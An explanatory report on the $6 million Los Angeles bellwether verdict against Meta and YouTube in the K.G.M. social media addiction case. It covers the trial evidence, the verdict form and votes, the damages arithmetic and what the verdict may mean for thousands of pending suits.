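# The $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube as a test case for pending social media addiction suits

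## What is a bellwether trial, and which cases were waiting on this one?

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube legally responsible for harming a young woman known as K.G.M., and awarded her $6 million. She said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Since 2022, young people, parents, school districts and state governments in the United States have filed thousands of similar suits against one or more of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat. K.G.M.'s was the first of the personal injury suits to reach a verdict, and the court tried it as a bellwether.

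In a bellwether trial, a court fully tries one of many similar cases so that both sides can see how a jury responds. The verdict decides only the dispute between that plaintiff and those defendants, and the other plaintiffs still have to prove their cases or settle them. No part of a verdict can bind another court except in limited circumstances.

In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, explains that lawyers use bellwether trials to learn whether the plaintiffs' claims are likely to succeed across the other cases and, if so, how much each case is worth. Once they have an estimate, they can negotiate. Goldman compares the process to statistical sampling. One verdict is a very small sample, and a bellwether that settles adds nothing to the sample because no jury decides the case.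 So far, K.G.M.'s case is the only California bellwether to have produced a verdict.

### Why courts group similar suits

The plaintiffs all need much the same evidence, namely the companies' internal documents, testimony from the same executives, and experts on whether an app can damage a teenager's mental health. The companies also raise much the same defences each time. One judge can handle these shared issues once, whereas dozens of judges would repeat the work and sometimes contradict each other. The suits stay separate, unlike in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone and the whole class shares one result.

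Courts can't realistically try all the cases one after another. The K.G.M. trial took about eight weeks, from 27 January to 25 March. At that pace, a single courtroom would need roughly 460 years to try 3,000 cases.

In the federal courts, a group of judges called the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation decides which suits to put together. The judge who receives them handles everything up to trial, and the panel can then send a case that has neither failed nor settled back to the court where it began. This process is routine, and the panel's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statistical Analysis* counts 37,735 civil actions that entered such groups in the year to September 2025. It is also slow. Insurance Business' *MDL wave poised to reshape 2026 casualty landscape* reports that Verisk, a data company that serves insurers, puts the average starting year of the groups still active at 2019.

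California's state courts have their own version, called a judicial council coordinated proceeding. The social media suits ended up in both systems, and Axios' *Inside the massive social media addiction cases* (2025) describes the two groups as running in tandem.

The California coordinated proceeding (JCCP 5255), before Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Superior Court in Los Angeles, includes injury cases from families and cases from school districts. K.G.M.'s suit was part of this proceeding. Some plaintiffs come from other states, including teenagers from Florida, Illinois and Mississippi whose cases have come close to trial.

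The federal multidistrict litigation (MDL 3047) is in Oakland, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The plaintiffs include families, school districts, local governments and state attorneys general. The first bellwether trial there was to be the case of a small, rural school district in Kentucky, but all four companies settled before it began.

### How a case becomes a bellwether

Accounts differ on how K.G.M.'s case came to go first. AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) describes it as randomly selected. According to Tech Policy Press' *Social media giants on trial in California as courts revisit tech immunity*, the court chose it to go first, knowing the result would probably influence settlement talks for thousands of other plaintiffs. Both could be true if a random draw filled the pool and the judge then picked the order.

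The cases for the later rounds have been chosen quite deliberately. In June 2026 Kuhl approved a pool of 24 plaintiffs for the third wave of trials, with categories for different kinds of harm, such as sleep disorders and body dysmorphia (a distressing fixation on flaws in one's appearance). The Daily Journal's *Broader bellwether pool for social media addiction litigation* (2026) reported that the companies had tried to narrow those categories.

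By September, eight cases in what was apparently the same newer pool were going forward to further discovery, the stage at which the sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Three others had dropped out because the plaintiffs' lawyers couldn't reach their clients. After discovery, the two sides recommend which of the eight should go to trial. The plaintiffs wanted to narrow the list of cases before paying for expert reports, but the companies wanted the reports first, and Kuhl sided with the companies, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* (2026).

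These arguments matter because each side wants its strongest cases tried first. The companies would prefer a bellwether plaintiff whose troubles began long before she opened an account, and the plaintiffs a heavy user with no earlier history of illness. Lawyers on both sides learn less about the cases in between from trying either one.

Once the court has picked a case, it runs like any other civil suit. The judge first decides whether the plaintiff has enough evidence to put before a jury. Kuhl did this for the first California cases on 5 November 2025, cutting a negligence allegation from one and letting the other claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025) reported. The jurors then hear which apps one person used and from what age, what happened to her, and what else was going on in her life.

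Kuhl also joined the cases of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., for a single trial in October 2026. The companies objected that differences in the pair's social media use, mental health histories and injuries could confuse jurors. Kuhl found the cases similar enough for one jury, according to the Daily Journal's *2 social media addiction plaintiffs will face platforms together* (2026). Joint trials would resolve the pending cases faster, but both plaintiffs settled before the jury heard the case.

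### Who is suing, and for what

Individuals and families seek money for injuries to a particular young person. In California they use a shared master complaint of 15 May 2023, which sets out the common allegations so that each plaintiff doesn't have to write them again. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta, Google and others lawsuits (re minors' social media addiction, USA)* records that the complaint seeks both compensatory and punitive damages. K.G.M. won both compensatory damages, which make up for harm such as the cost of treatment, lost earnings, and pain and distress, and punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others.

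School districts are suing for their own losses, saying that social media addiction has harmed their pupils' mental health and that schools have had to pay to deal with the consequences. Many sue for public nuisance, a claim that somebody has interfered with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. They need different evidence from K.G.M. because a district has to show what it spent and why, which a single pupil's medical history can't show.

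States sue to enforce the law. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists allegations that the company broke state consumer protection laws and the federal law on children's online privacy. The states want civil penalties (fines paid to the government), disgorgement (giving up profits from unlawful conduct), and court orders that would change how the platforms work. Twenty-nine of them sued Meta together in the federal group, while others, including New Mexico and Tennessee, sued in their own courts. Most of the states' claims against Meta ended in a settlement in August 2026. That settlement does not bind individual plaintiffs, according to the legal observers in California Courts Newsroom's *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (2026).

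Meta told investors that plaintiffs in some of these cases were seeking amounts in the high tens of billions of dollars. It also disclosed claims outside both groups. Since November 2024, lawyers for more than 100,000 people have demanded arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court case, over harms they attribute to Instagram.

Most of the injury cases are based on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone. Failure to warn is the more specific claim that the company knew or should have known of a risk and didn't tell users. A plaintiff can sometimes win on this claim even if the product's design was reasonable, as long as a warning would have made a difference.

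The main legal obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 US law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If somebody posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook. The plaintiffs therefore bring design claims, which target features such as infinite scroll (a feed that never ends) and autoplay rather than the posts and videos those features deliver. Whether the design can be separated from the content is among the most contested questions in the litigation.

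### How many cases there are

Published counts differ, mostly because they measure different things on different days. An "action" is one lawsuit, which can have several plaintiffs, such as a teenager and both her parents. The official federal figure comes from the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026). The best available figure for California is a round number that Kuhl gave at a hearing. Older figures come from Calvert's *Federal Multidistrict Litigation and Social Media Addiction* (2025) and from *Landmark 2026 Social Media Cases* (2026), a fact sheet by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group.

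| Group | Date | Count | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 1 October 2025 | more than 2,000 | lawsuits | Calvert |
| Federal | 3 August 2026 | 3,137 | pending actions | Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation |
| California | January 2026 | more than 1,600 | plaintiffs | Tech Oversight Project |
| California | 9 September 2026 | about 3,000 | cases | Daily Journal |
| California | 5 November 2026 | over 3,000 | cases | Bansal |

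The two groups have about 6,000 cases between them. The federal group grew by about half in the ten months to August 2026, a period that includes the K.G.M. verdict, but we can't tell from these totals how many people sued because of it. Very few of the federal cases have finished. Of the 3,312 in the panel's historical total, only 175 had left the list by August, nearly four years after the group began. The group was the fifteenth largest of 162 federal groups by pending actions. The largest, over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, had 68,914.

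School districts are harder to count. Lawyers for the Kentucky district said 1,200 other districts had cases on file, a number that AsiaOne repeats. That may or may not include the 250 or more that a Tech Oversight Project fact sheet listed in California. The same fact sheet gives "235+" plaintiffs for the federal group, which can't be a full count, because Calvert had reported more than 2,000 federal lawsuits three months earlier.

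### Timeline

- January 2022: Plaintiffs begin to sue Meta over social media addiction.
- 6 October 2022: The federal suits come together in the Northern District of California.
- 24 October 2022: The California coordinated proceeding begins.
- March 2023: States start to file their own suits.
- 15 May 2023: The California plaintiffs file their master complaint.
- July 2023: K.G.M. sues, aged 17.
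- 5 November 2025: Judge Kuhl clears the first California cases for trial.
- 27 January 2026: The K.G.M. trial begins against Meta and YouTube, after Snap and TikTok settle with her.
- 24 March 2026: A New Mexico jury finds against Meta in that state's own case, with a penalty of $375 million.
- 25 March 2026: The Los Angeles jury returns the K.G.M. verdict.
- June 2026: Judge Kuhl refuses to overturn the verdict.
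- Mid-2026: All four companies settle with the Kentucky school district.
- July 2026: Meta and YouTube appeal against the K.G.M. verdict.
- 22 July 2026: A Florida teenager, R.K.C., drops his case against Meta five days before trial, as reported in Law360's *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*. He had already settled with the other three companies.
- 10 August 2026: A federal appeals court rules that the companies must face more than 3,000 federal suits, according to The Straits Times' *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026).
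- 26 August 2026: Meta announces a settlement with dozens of states, worth up to $17.1 billion.
- 30 October 2026: Meta settles in the second Los Angeles trial during jury selection, as reported in Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.
- 2 November 2026: Snap, the last defendant left in that trial, settles with both teenagers.
- December 2026: The California cases await their next trial date, 16 March 2027, with another to follow on 6 August.

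## What did the jury find, and how was the $6 million made up?

The jury found that Meta and YouTube were both negligent in how they designed or ran their platforms, that both failed to warn users of the danger, and that K.G.M. was harmed as a result. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed on liability, and nine agreed on the damages.

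### K.G.M.'s history

K.G.M., whom her lawyers called Kaley in court, grew up in Chico, California, and was 20 when she testified in February 2026. She began watching YouTube at six. At eight she lied about her age to open her own account, and by ten she had uploaded 240 videos. She set up nine more accounts to like and comment on her own videos, as Courthouse News' *Plaintiff testifies in landmark social media addiction trial* reported.

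She joined Instagram at nine without her mother's knowledge. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) gives her age as 11, but reports from the day she testified give it as nine. Both ages are below Instagram's minimum of 13.

K.G.M. told the jury that she was on social media "all day long", and one day she spent 16 hours on Instagram. When her mother made her leave her phone in the living room overnight, she fetched it after her mother went to bed and put it back before morning, according to Gulf News' *US plaintiff decries harmful social media addiction*.

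She blamed particular features for much of this. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial*, that notifications gave her a "rush" and that she would go to the bathroom at school to check them. She used a filter on almost all the photos she posted on Instagram. Her lawyers also blamed infinite scroll and autoplay. K.G.M. had said under oath before the trial that autoplay contributed to her addiction and that infinite scroll harmed her. Judge Kuhl relied on that evidence in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), which sent the case to a jury.

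K.G.M. alleged that social media had caused or worsened her anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. She also said she had lost sleep, hobbies and the chance to make friends. Other users bullied her on YouTube, but she kept going back because being away bothered her more than the bullying did.

That last point helped her because of Section 230. The jurors could not hold either company liable for letting other people's content appear or for recommending it. According to the instructions quoted in AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, they could consider only harm from the platforms' design or operation. They could therefore count a feature that kept her coming back to cruel comments against YouTube, but not the comments themselves.

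### What the companies knew

TikTok and Snap had settled with K.G.M. before the trial, which left Meta and Google as the defendants. Mark Lanier, her lead trial lawyer, opened the case on 9 February. He relied heavily on the companies' own documents, and *Google lawyer on YouTube* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) describes several of them. In one exchange, a Meta employee said Instagram was "like a drug" and called the staff "basically pushers". Internal Google documents compared some of the company's products to a casino.

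Lanier also showed the jury a Meta study called Project Myst, which surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. He said Meta learned from it that children who had been through trauma or stress were particularly vulnerable to addiction, and that parental supervision made little difference. If that summary is fair, the study weakened Meta's main defence, that K.G.M. had a troubled home life, because it was evidence that Meta knew such children were at greater risk.

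Other documents concerned children below Meta's minimum age. In 2018 Meta staff wrote that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens". A 2020 document showed that Meta had studied 11-year-olds and found them four times as likely to keep coming back, but reports differ on the comparison. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) gives it as 11-year-olds against older users on Facebook, while the same outlet's verdict report gives it as Instagram against competing apps.

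Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified on 18 February. Lanier asked him about goals for increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, and Zuckerberg said he couldn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old. He denied that Meta designs its platforms to maximise the time people spend on them, and asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. K.G.M. testified eight days later that she couldn't stop using social media.

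Lanier also pressed Zuckerberg on beauty filters. Experts hired by Meta had concluded that the filters contributed to body-image problems among girls, but Zuckerberg had decided against removing them, calling removal "paternalistic". He told the jury that Instagram had compromised by allowing the filters without recommending them.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had testified a week earlier. He distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use", meaning spending more time on Instagram than a person feels good about. When Lanier confronted him with a podcast interview in which he had used the word "addiction", Mosseri replied that he had probably used it too casually (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of 'addiction' to describe smartphones*). Asked about K.G.M.'s 16-hour day, he said, "That sounds like problematic use" (Gaydio, *Instagram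 use can be problematic but not addictive, says app's chief*).

Mosseri also said that Instagram makes less money from teenagers than from any other age group, because they rarely click on ads and many have little to spend. Lanier answered with research showing that people who join young tend to stay longer. Both claims can be true, since a company could accept low revenue from a 13-year-old to have her as a customer at 30.

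Against YouTube, Lanier used what the company called its "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of raising viewing to more than a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. The target shows that YouTube wanted people to watch more, but not that anyone there thought longer viewing harmed children. Meta's internal messages were more direct on that point.

### What made K.G.M. ill

Internal documents could show what the companies knew, but K.G.M. also had to prove that the platforms had harmed her, and Meta fought hardest on that point. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* (2026), Meta's spokesperson said the jury's only task was to decide whether her struggles "would have existed without Instagram". After the verdict, Meta repeated that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single ...".

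Meta had extensive evidence about K.G.M.'s family. Her father moved out when she was three. Her mother sometimes hit her and called her stupid, and her older sister attempted suicide when K.G.M. was 13. K.G.M. also had a learning disability, and other children bullied her at school. Her lawyers argued that some of the family evidence was irrelevant and would prejudice the jury, while Meta said the jurors needed all of it to decide what had harmed her.

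Phyllis Jones, one of Meta's lawyers, played the jurors recordings of K.G.M.'s mother shouting. K.G.M. had told Lanier that she wouldn't now describe her mother's behaviour as abuse or neglect. Under cross-examination, she agreed that her mother had been physically and emotionally abusive when K.G.M. was harming herself, in about the sixth grade.

Jones referred K.G.M. nearly 20 times to the transcript of her 2025 deposition, the sworn interview she gave before the trial. K.G.M. was now playing down the effect of particular family events on her mental health, though she had often said the opposite in the deposition. She told the jury she might have misspoken the first time. This was probably the most damaging part of her testimony, but it showed that her family had contributed to her problems without ruling out that the platforms had too.

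Meta also had some support from her medical records. Paul Schmidt, Meta's lead trial lawyer, said that three of the professionals who had treated her believed social media addiction exists, but none had diagnosed her with it. One of them, Dr Thomas Suberman, recalled in a recorded deposition that social media was "not the through-line" of her main problems. K.G.M. said she had never raised the subject because she expected to be told to give up the apps, which she didn't want to do.

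Other evidence helped K.G.M.'s case. Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist's testimony* reports that Victoria Burke, a therapist who saw her for about six months in 2019, testified that social media was a contributing factor. Burke said events online could "make or break" K.G.M.'s mood, although Burke's notes from the time focused more on school, bullying and family. Luciano-Adams's *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff's Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial* reports that in April 2021 K.G.M. told another therapist she was having panic attacks, and named both social media and family dynamics as contributing factors.

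Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as "the cause" of her problems. That is compatible with Burke's evidence, because Burke called it one cause among several.

The expert witnesses were divided in a similar way. Dr Anna Lembke, an addiction psychiatrist at Stanford University, identified nine features of Instagram and YouTube as potentially addictive for young users (Swift, 2026, *Plaintiff's addiction expert faces Meta cross-examination in social media trial*). Her evidence concerned general causation, or whether the platforms can cause this kind of harm at all.

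Dr Kara Bagot also addressed specific causation, meaning whether the platforms had harmed K.G.M. in particular, and concluded that K.G.M. was addicted. Schmidt cross-examined Bagot for two days. According to California Insider's *Social Media Is Changing Children's Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial*, the defence pointed out that Bagot had spent only a few hours with K.G.M., while other professionals who disagreed with her had spent hundreds.

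The companies called Dr Sonia Krishna, a child and adolescent psychiatrist, who blamed K.G.M.'s mental health struggles on genetics and outside stress. Krishna thought K.G.M. had used the apps as a coping mechanism and would probably have had the same struggles without them (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media*). K.G.M.'s lawyer attacked Krishna's qualifications to speak about addiction and her fee of $1,000 an hour (Daily Journal, 2026, *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool*).

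Coping and addiction are hard to distinguish, though. A child might open an app to get away from an argument at home, then find that she can't put it down, which might cause more arguments. K.G.M. said that most of her fights with her mother were about her phone, and a psychiatrist from the University of California, Los Angeles, told the jury that her addiction had contributed to the friction between them (Clough, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Fed Girl's Conflict With Mom, Jury Told*).

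Google spent less time on her family and more on what kind of service YouTube is. The company calls it "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site". Its lawyer, Luis Li, compared it to Netflix and said people mostly watch it on their televisions. He also told the jurors that users could switch off or adjust every YouTube feature Lanier had criticised.

Li's best evidence was K.G.M.'s viewing data, which showed that over five years she had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube, including only 1 minute and 14 seconds on Shorts, the short vertical videos that use infinite scroll. Li said that about 10,000 pages of medical records contained only one reference to YouTube, to a video K.G.M. used to help her sleep. K.G.M. had said under oath before the trial that she wasn't addicted to YouTube, but at trial she said that she had been.

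Those averages cover recent years, and both sides said she used YouTube less as she got older. Shorts launched only in 2020, when she was about 14. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how much she watched at eight or ten, when she was uploading hundreds of videos.

### The verdict form

Kuhl told the jurors to treat the case against each company as if it were a separate lawsuit, so each had its own form. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta contains seven questions, and the *Verdict Form* for YouTube contains the same seven. In plain words, they are:

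1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating its platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to a minor who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't realise this?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company in the same position have warned users or told them how to use the platform safely?
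7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to every question for both companies.

Questions 1 and 2 cover negligence, and questions 3 to 7 cover failure to warn. K.G.M. won on both claims, but she could have won on either alone, because a juror who answered no to question 1 still went on to question 3.

The verdict depended heavily on the words "substantial factor" in questions 2 and 7. In California a substantial factor has to be more than trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial* that Lanier used a cupcake to explain this in his closing argument. He said it contained very little baking soda, but the baking soda was a substantial factor in making it rise. Under this test, the jurors could accept nearly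 everything Meta had shown about K.G.M.'s family and still find against the company.

For question 7, the jurors had evidence from K.G.M.'s mother, who said she learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps. She said she would never have given K.G.M. a phone if she had known earlier. She was speaking in hindsight, but the companies could hardly point to a warning she had ignored. Meta didn't dispute that neither mother nor daughter had ever seen a safety warning about Instagram.

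The jurors found the design or operation of Instagram negligent, but they did not have to say which features had harmed K.G.M., so we don't know whether they blamed infinite scroll, notifications, filters or all of them together. They also did not have to say whether she was addicted, and the word "addiction" does not appear on the verdict forms.

A third *Verdict Form* dealt with damages. The jurors first had to set one damages figure for K.G.M.'s harm, covering both claims. They then divided responsibility for that harm between the defendants in percentages totaling 100. The form listed only Meta and YouTube, so the jurors could not assign a share to TikTok, Snapchat or her family. The jury's split of 70% to Meta and 30% to YouTube therefore compares only those two companies, and it is not a finding that Instagram caused 70% of her problems.

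The jury answered yes to the last two questions on that form, finding that both Meta and YouTube had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". California requires such a finding before a jury can award punitive damages. K.G.M. had to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not". Legally, malice can include despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the jurors didn't have to believe that anyone at either company wanted to hurt children.

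### The votes

The jury voted 10-2 for K.G.M. on every question about negligence and failure to warn, according to Good Morning America. The Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reported that jurors split 9-3 on the amount of compensation and how to divide it. They also split 9-3 on punitive damages.

California's constitution allows three-quarters of a civil jury, or nine of twelve jurors, to return a verdict, while a criminal conviction needs all twelve. The civil rule stops one or two holdouts from forcing a retrial. Meta quickly pointed out that the jurors had not been unanimous.

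The jury sided with K.G.M. on liability by one vote more than required, and on damages by exactly the number required. If one more juror had voted no on damages, the jury would have had to keep deliberating, and a lasting deadlock could have meant retrying at least part of the case.

The jurors deliberated for about 43 hours over nine days before reaching their main verdict. The foreman, who gave his name only as Matthew, said they took that long because they were working through all the evidence, not because they were divided, according to The Standard's *He's the guru juror says Zuckerberg's testimony sealed Meta's fate*.

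### How the award adds up

| | Meta | YouTube | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The compensatory figures follow from the percentages. The jury set the punitive damages separately, after a hearing the same day at which each side had 20 minutes to speak.

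Kuhl told the jurors to value each company by its stockholders' equity, meaning its assets minus its debts. That came to $217 billion for Meta and $415 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Lanier told the jury, "You've got to talk to Meta in Meta money". He used a jar of M&Ms, each standing for a billion dollars, and took out a few to show how little such a loss would affect the companies.

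Li and Schmidt described the safety features that the companies had introduced. Li apologised to K.G.M. on YouTube's behalf for what she had suffered. Schmidt reminded the jurors that punitive damages could concern only K.G.M.'s case, not harm to anyone else (Baehr, 2026, *Jurors cite combined evidence, question Zuckerberg testimony in social media addiction trial*).

The jury took about 40 minutes to decide. Its punitive award was far less than the amount represented by one of Lanier's M&Ms, and he told reporters that he would have expected a bigger number. The jurors don't seem to have scaled the punishment to each company's wealth. Alphabet's equity was almost twice Meta's, but YouTube has to pay less than half as much as Meta. The punitive damages follow the same 70/30 split as the jury's division of responsibility.

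### What the jurors said

Two of the twelve jurors, Matthew and a woman who gave her name as Victoria, spoke to reporters after the verdict. Matthew said no single piece of evidence had decided the case. Victoria said Zuckerberg had changed his testimony a couple of times and that this "didn't sit well with us". She thought he should have known what he would say before he took the stand.

The jurors said they decided the size of the award by estimating what an average person might earn and considering what K.G.M. had been through and the kind of job she could hold down. She was working as a personal shopper at Walmart at the time of the trial.

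Reports differ on which part of the award this reasoning produced. The Daily Journal applies it to the whole $6 million, and Baehr to the punitive damages. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Jury Finds Meta, Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial*, reports that Victoria applied it to the $3 million in compensation. The last version makes the most sense, because lost earnings are a harm and have little to do with punishment. It also implies a plausible average income, since $3 million over a 45-year working life is about $67,000 a year, whereas $6 million would be about $133,000.

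On the punitive damages, Victoria said of the companies, "We wanted them to feel it", but she also said some jurors hesitated to go higher because K.G.M., who is 20, would receive the money as a lump sum rather than through a trust. That concern is unrelated to how badly Meta and YouTube behaved, so at least some jurors may have thought the companies deserved a heavier punishment than the one they voted for.

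## Is $6 million a large sum for companies of this size?

The $6 million award is tiny compared with either company's profit. Meta (2026) reported net income (profit after tax) of $60.46 billion for 2025, which is about $165.6 million a day. At that rate, Meta earns $6 million in about 52 minutes and its $4.2 million share of the award in about 37 minutes.

Even this comparison slightly overstates the award's relative size, because a one-off tax charge reduced Meta's 2025 profit. The non-cash charge was $15.93 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Without it, Meta would have made about $209 million a day, and $6 million would be 41 minutes of profit.

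Alphabet's profit in 2025 was about $132 billion, or $362 million a day. YouTube's $1.8 million share of the verdict equals about seven minutes of that profit, and the full $6 million equals about 24 minutes. Alphabet doesn't publish a separate profit figure for YouTube, so we can't make the same comparison for YouTube alone.

The jurors had figures for stockholders' equity rather than profit, but the result is similar. Meta's share of the award is about one fifty-thousandth of its equity. At that rate, a person with a net worth of $200,000 would pay about $4. At the rate of YouTube's share to Alphabet's equity, the same person would pay 87 cents.

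The companies have also paid far larger penalties. In *Meta and Alphabet's Verdict Turns Social Media Tide*, Lee (2026) mentions a $5 billion fine on Meta from the US Federal Trade Commission and a $3.5 billion European Union penalty for Google. Lee calls $6 million "a mere pittance" by comparison, but thinks this is the wrong way to look at the verdict.

### What the comparison leaves out

A company that can cover an award with an hour's profit has little financial reason to change its product because of that award alone. Total profit shows whether the company can afford the award, but Meta's financial reason to change also depends on how much it earns from each user and how many users could win similar awards.

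Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, and about 3.58 billion people used its apps each day, so it took in roughly $56 per daily user. K.G.M. used Instagram for about eleven years. American users bring in more than the average, but even at ten times the average, Meta would have taken in only about $6,200 from her in that time. Unless it wins its appeal, it owes her $4.2 million, about as much as it takes in from 75,000 average users in a year.

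The award is therefore very small for the whole company, even though it is very large for one user. In the BBC's *'We're having a moment'*, Santa Clara law professor Eric Goldman doubted that any social media service could afford to pay $6 million per injured user and called the cases a potentially existential threat.

Legal costs come on top of any damages, and Meta has to pay its lawyers and expert witnesses even in the cases it wins.

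Changes to the platforms could cost far more than either. The K.G.M. jury could award only money, but some other plaintiffs want court orders. The Kentucky school district's lawyers, for example, sought age verification, parental controls and action on constant notifications and autoplay, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). Meta made $196 billion from advertising in 2025. If design changes led people to spend less time on its apps and advertising revenue fell by 1%, Meta would lose almost $2 billion a year, more than 460 times what it owes K.G.M.

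### If the other plaintiffs won as much

The California group has just over 3,000 cases. If there were 3,300 and each cost Meta $4.2 million, the total would be about $13.9 billion, or 84 days of Meta's profit at the 2025 rate. Meta could pay that, but it would be a significant loss for shareholders.

That total assumes that every plaintiff is suing Meta, that all of them win, and that they each receive as much as K.G.M. did. None of these assumptions is likely to be true. Some of the California cases come from school districts, which claim a different kind of loss. Others may centre on TikTok or Snapchat. Some plaintiffs will drop out, as three did in a recent bellwether pool.

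Meta's share of responsibility will vary too. It would probably be lower if the verdict form listed four companies instead of two, and it would be 100% if Meta were the only defendant.

The amounts are even harder to predict. A jury could award nothing if it blames a plaintiff's family or earlier illness, or many times what K.G.M. received if the case involves a teenager's death. Most plaintiffs' cases will never reach a jury, and people who settle usually accept less than they might win at trial in exchange for a guaranteed payment.

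The table shows how much the total depends on these assumptions. Only the top row uses K.G.M.'s actual award, and the others are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Assumption about 3,300 cases | Cost to Meta | Days of 2025 profit |
|---|---|---|
| Every plaintiff gets $4.2 million from Meta | $13.9 billion | 84 |
| Every plaintiff gets compensation only ($2.1 million) | $6.9 billion | 42 |
| Half get compensation only and half get nothing | $3.5 billion | 21 |
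| All settle for a tenth of K.G.M.'s award ($420,000) | $1.4 billion | 8 |
| All get compensation, plus nine times as much in punitive damages | $69.3 billion | 418 |

The settlement row is probably closer than the top row to how such litigation ends, though the actual discount could be much smaller or larger than 90%.

These totals leave out the federal cases and anyone who hasn't sued yet. The 3,300 cases amount to fewer than one for every million people who use Meta's apps daily. More than 100,000 people have demanded arbitration over Instagram, and if each of them received $4.2 million, Meta would owe $420 billion, or about seven years of profit. Many of them may have much weaker claims than K.G.M., so that figure is not a prediction, but it helps explain Goldman's alarm.

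Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) puts the possible cost to the industry at up to $400 billion. That figure covers several companies and includes public nuisance claims, so it isn't comparable with the totals for Meta's injury cases.

### Why the punitive damages weren't higher

California has no fixed cap on punitive damages. Since *Neal v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (1978), its courts have reviewed awards by considering how bad the defendant's conduct was, how the award compares with the harm done, and how wealthy the defendant is. Wealth matters because a sum that would bankrupt a small shop might have little effect on Meta. In *Adams v. Murakami* (1991), the California Supreme Court required plaintiffs to produce evidence of the defendant's finances, which is why K.G.M.'s jurors heard about stockholders' equity.

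The US Constitution limits how much a defendant's wealth can increase a punitive award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages for a couple who had received $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and that a defendant's wealth can't justify an award that is otherwise unconstitutional. In *Simon v. San Paolo U.S. Holding* (2005), the California Supreme Court held that ratios well above nine or ten to one are suspect without special justification.

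This probably explains why The Next Web's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube built ‘addiction machines’ that harmed a child* gave $30 million as the most the jury could add in punitive damages under California law. That figure is ten times K.G.M.'s compensation. Even with the full $30 million, the total award would have been less than five hours of Meta's profit. An award large enough to make this one case expensive for Meta would have had little chance of surviving an appeal.

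The jury's one-to-one ratio is low compared with that ceiling, but less unusual when the compensation is already large. In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that the constitutional limit on punitive damages in such cases might be about equal to the compensation. The California Supreme Court applied that limit in *Roby v. McKesson* (2009), reducing an employee's punitive damages from $15 million to $1.9 million, the amount of her compensation. But the court thought the employer's conduct was at the low end of the wrongdoing that warrants punitive damages, and K.G.M.'s lawyers could have argued that harming children is much worse. The modest ratio makes the punitive damages harder for Meta and YouTube to challenge on appeal.

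The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) allowed the jurors to consider harm to other children when they judged how bad the companies' conduct was, but not to punish the companies directly for that harm. Those children have to bring their own claims.

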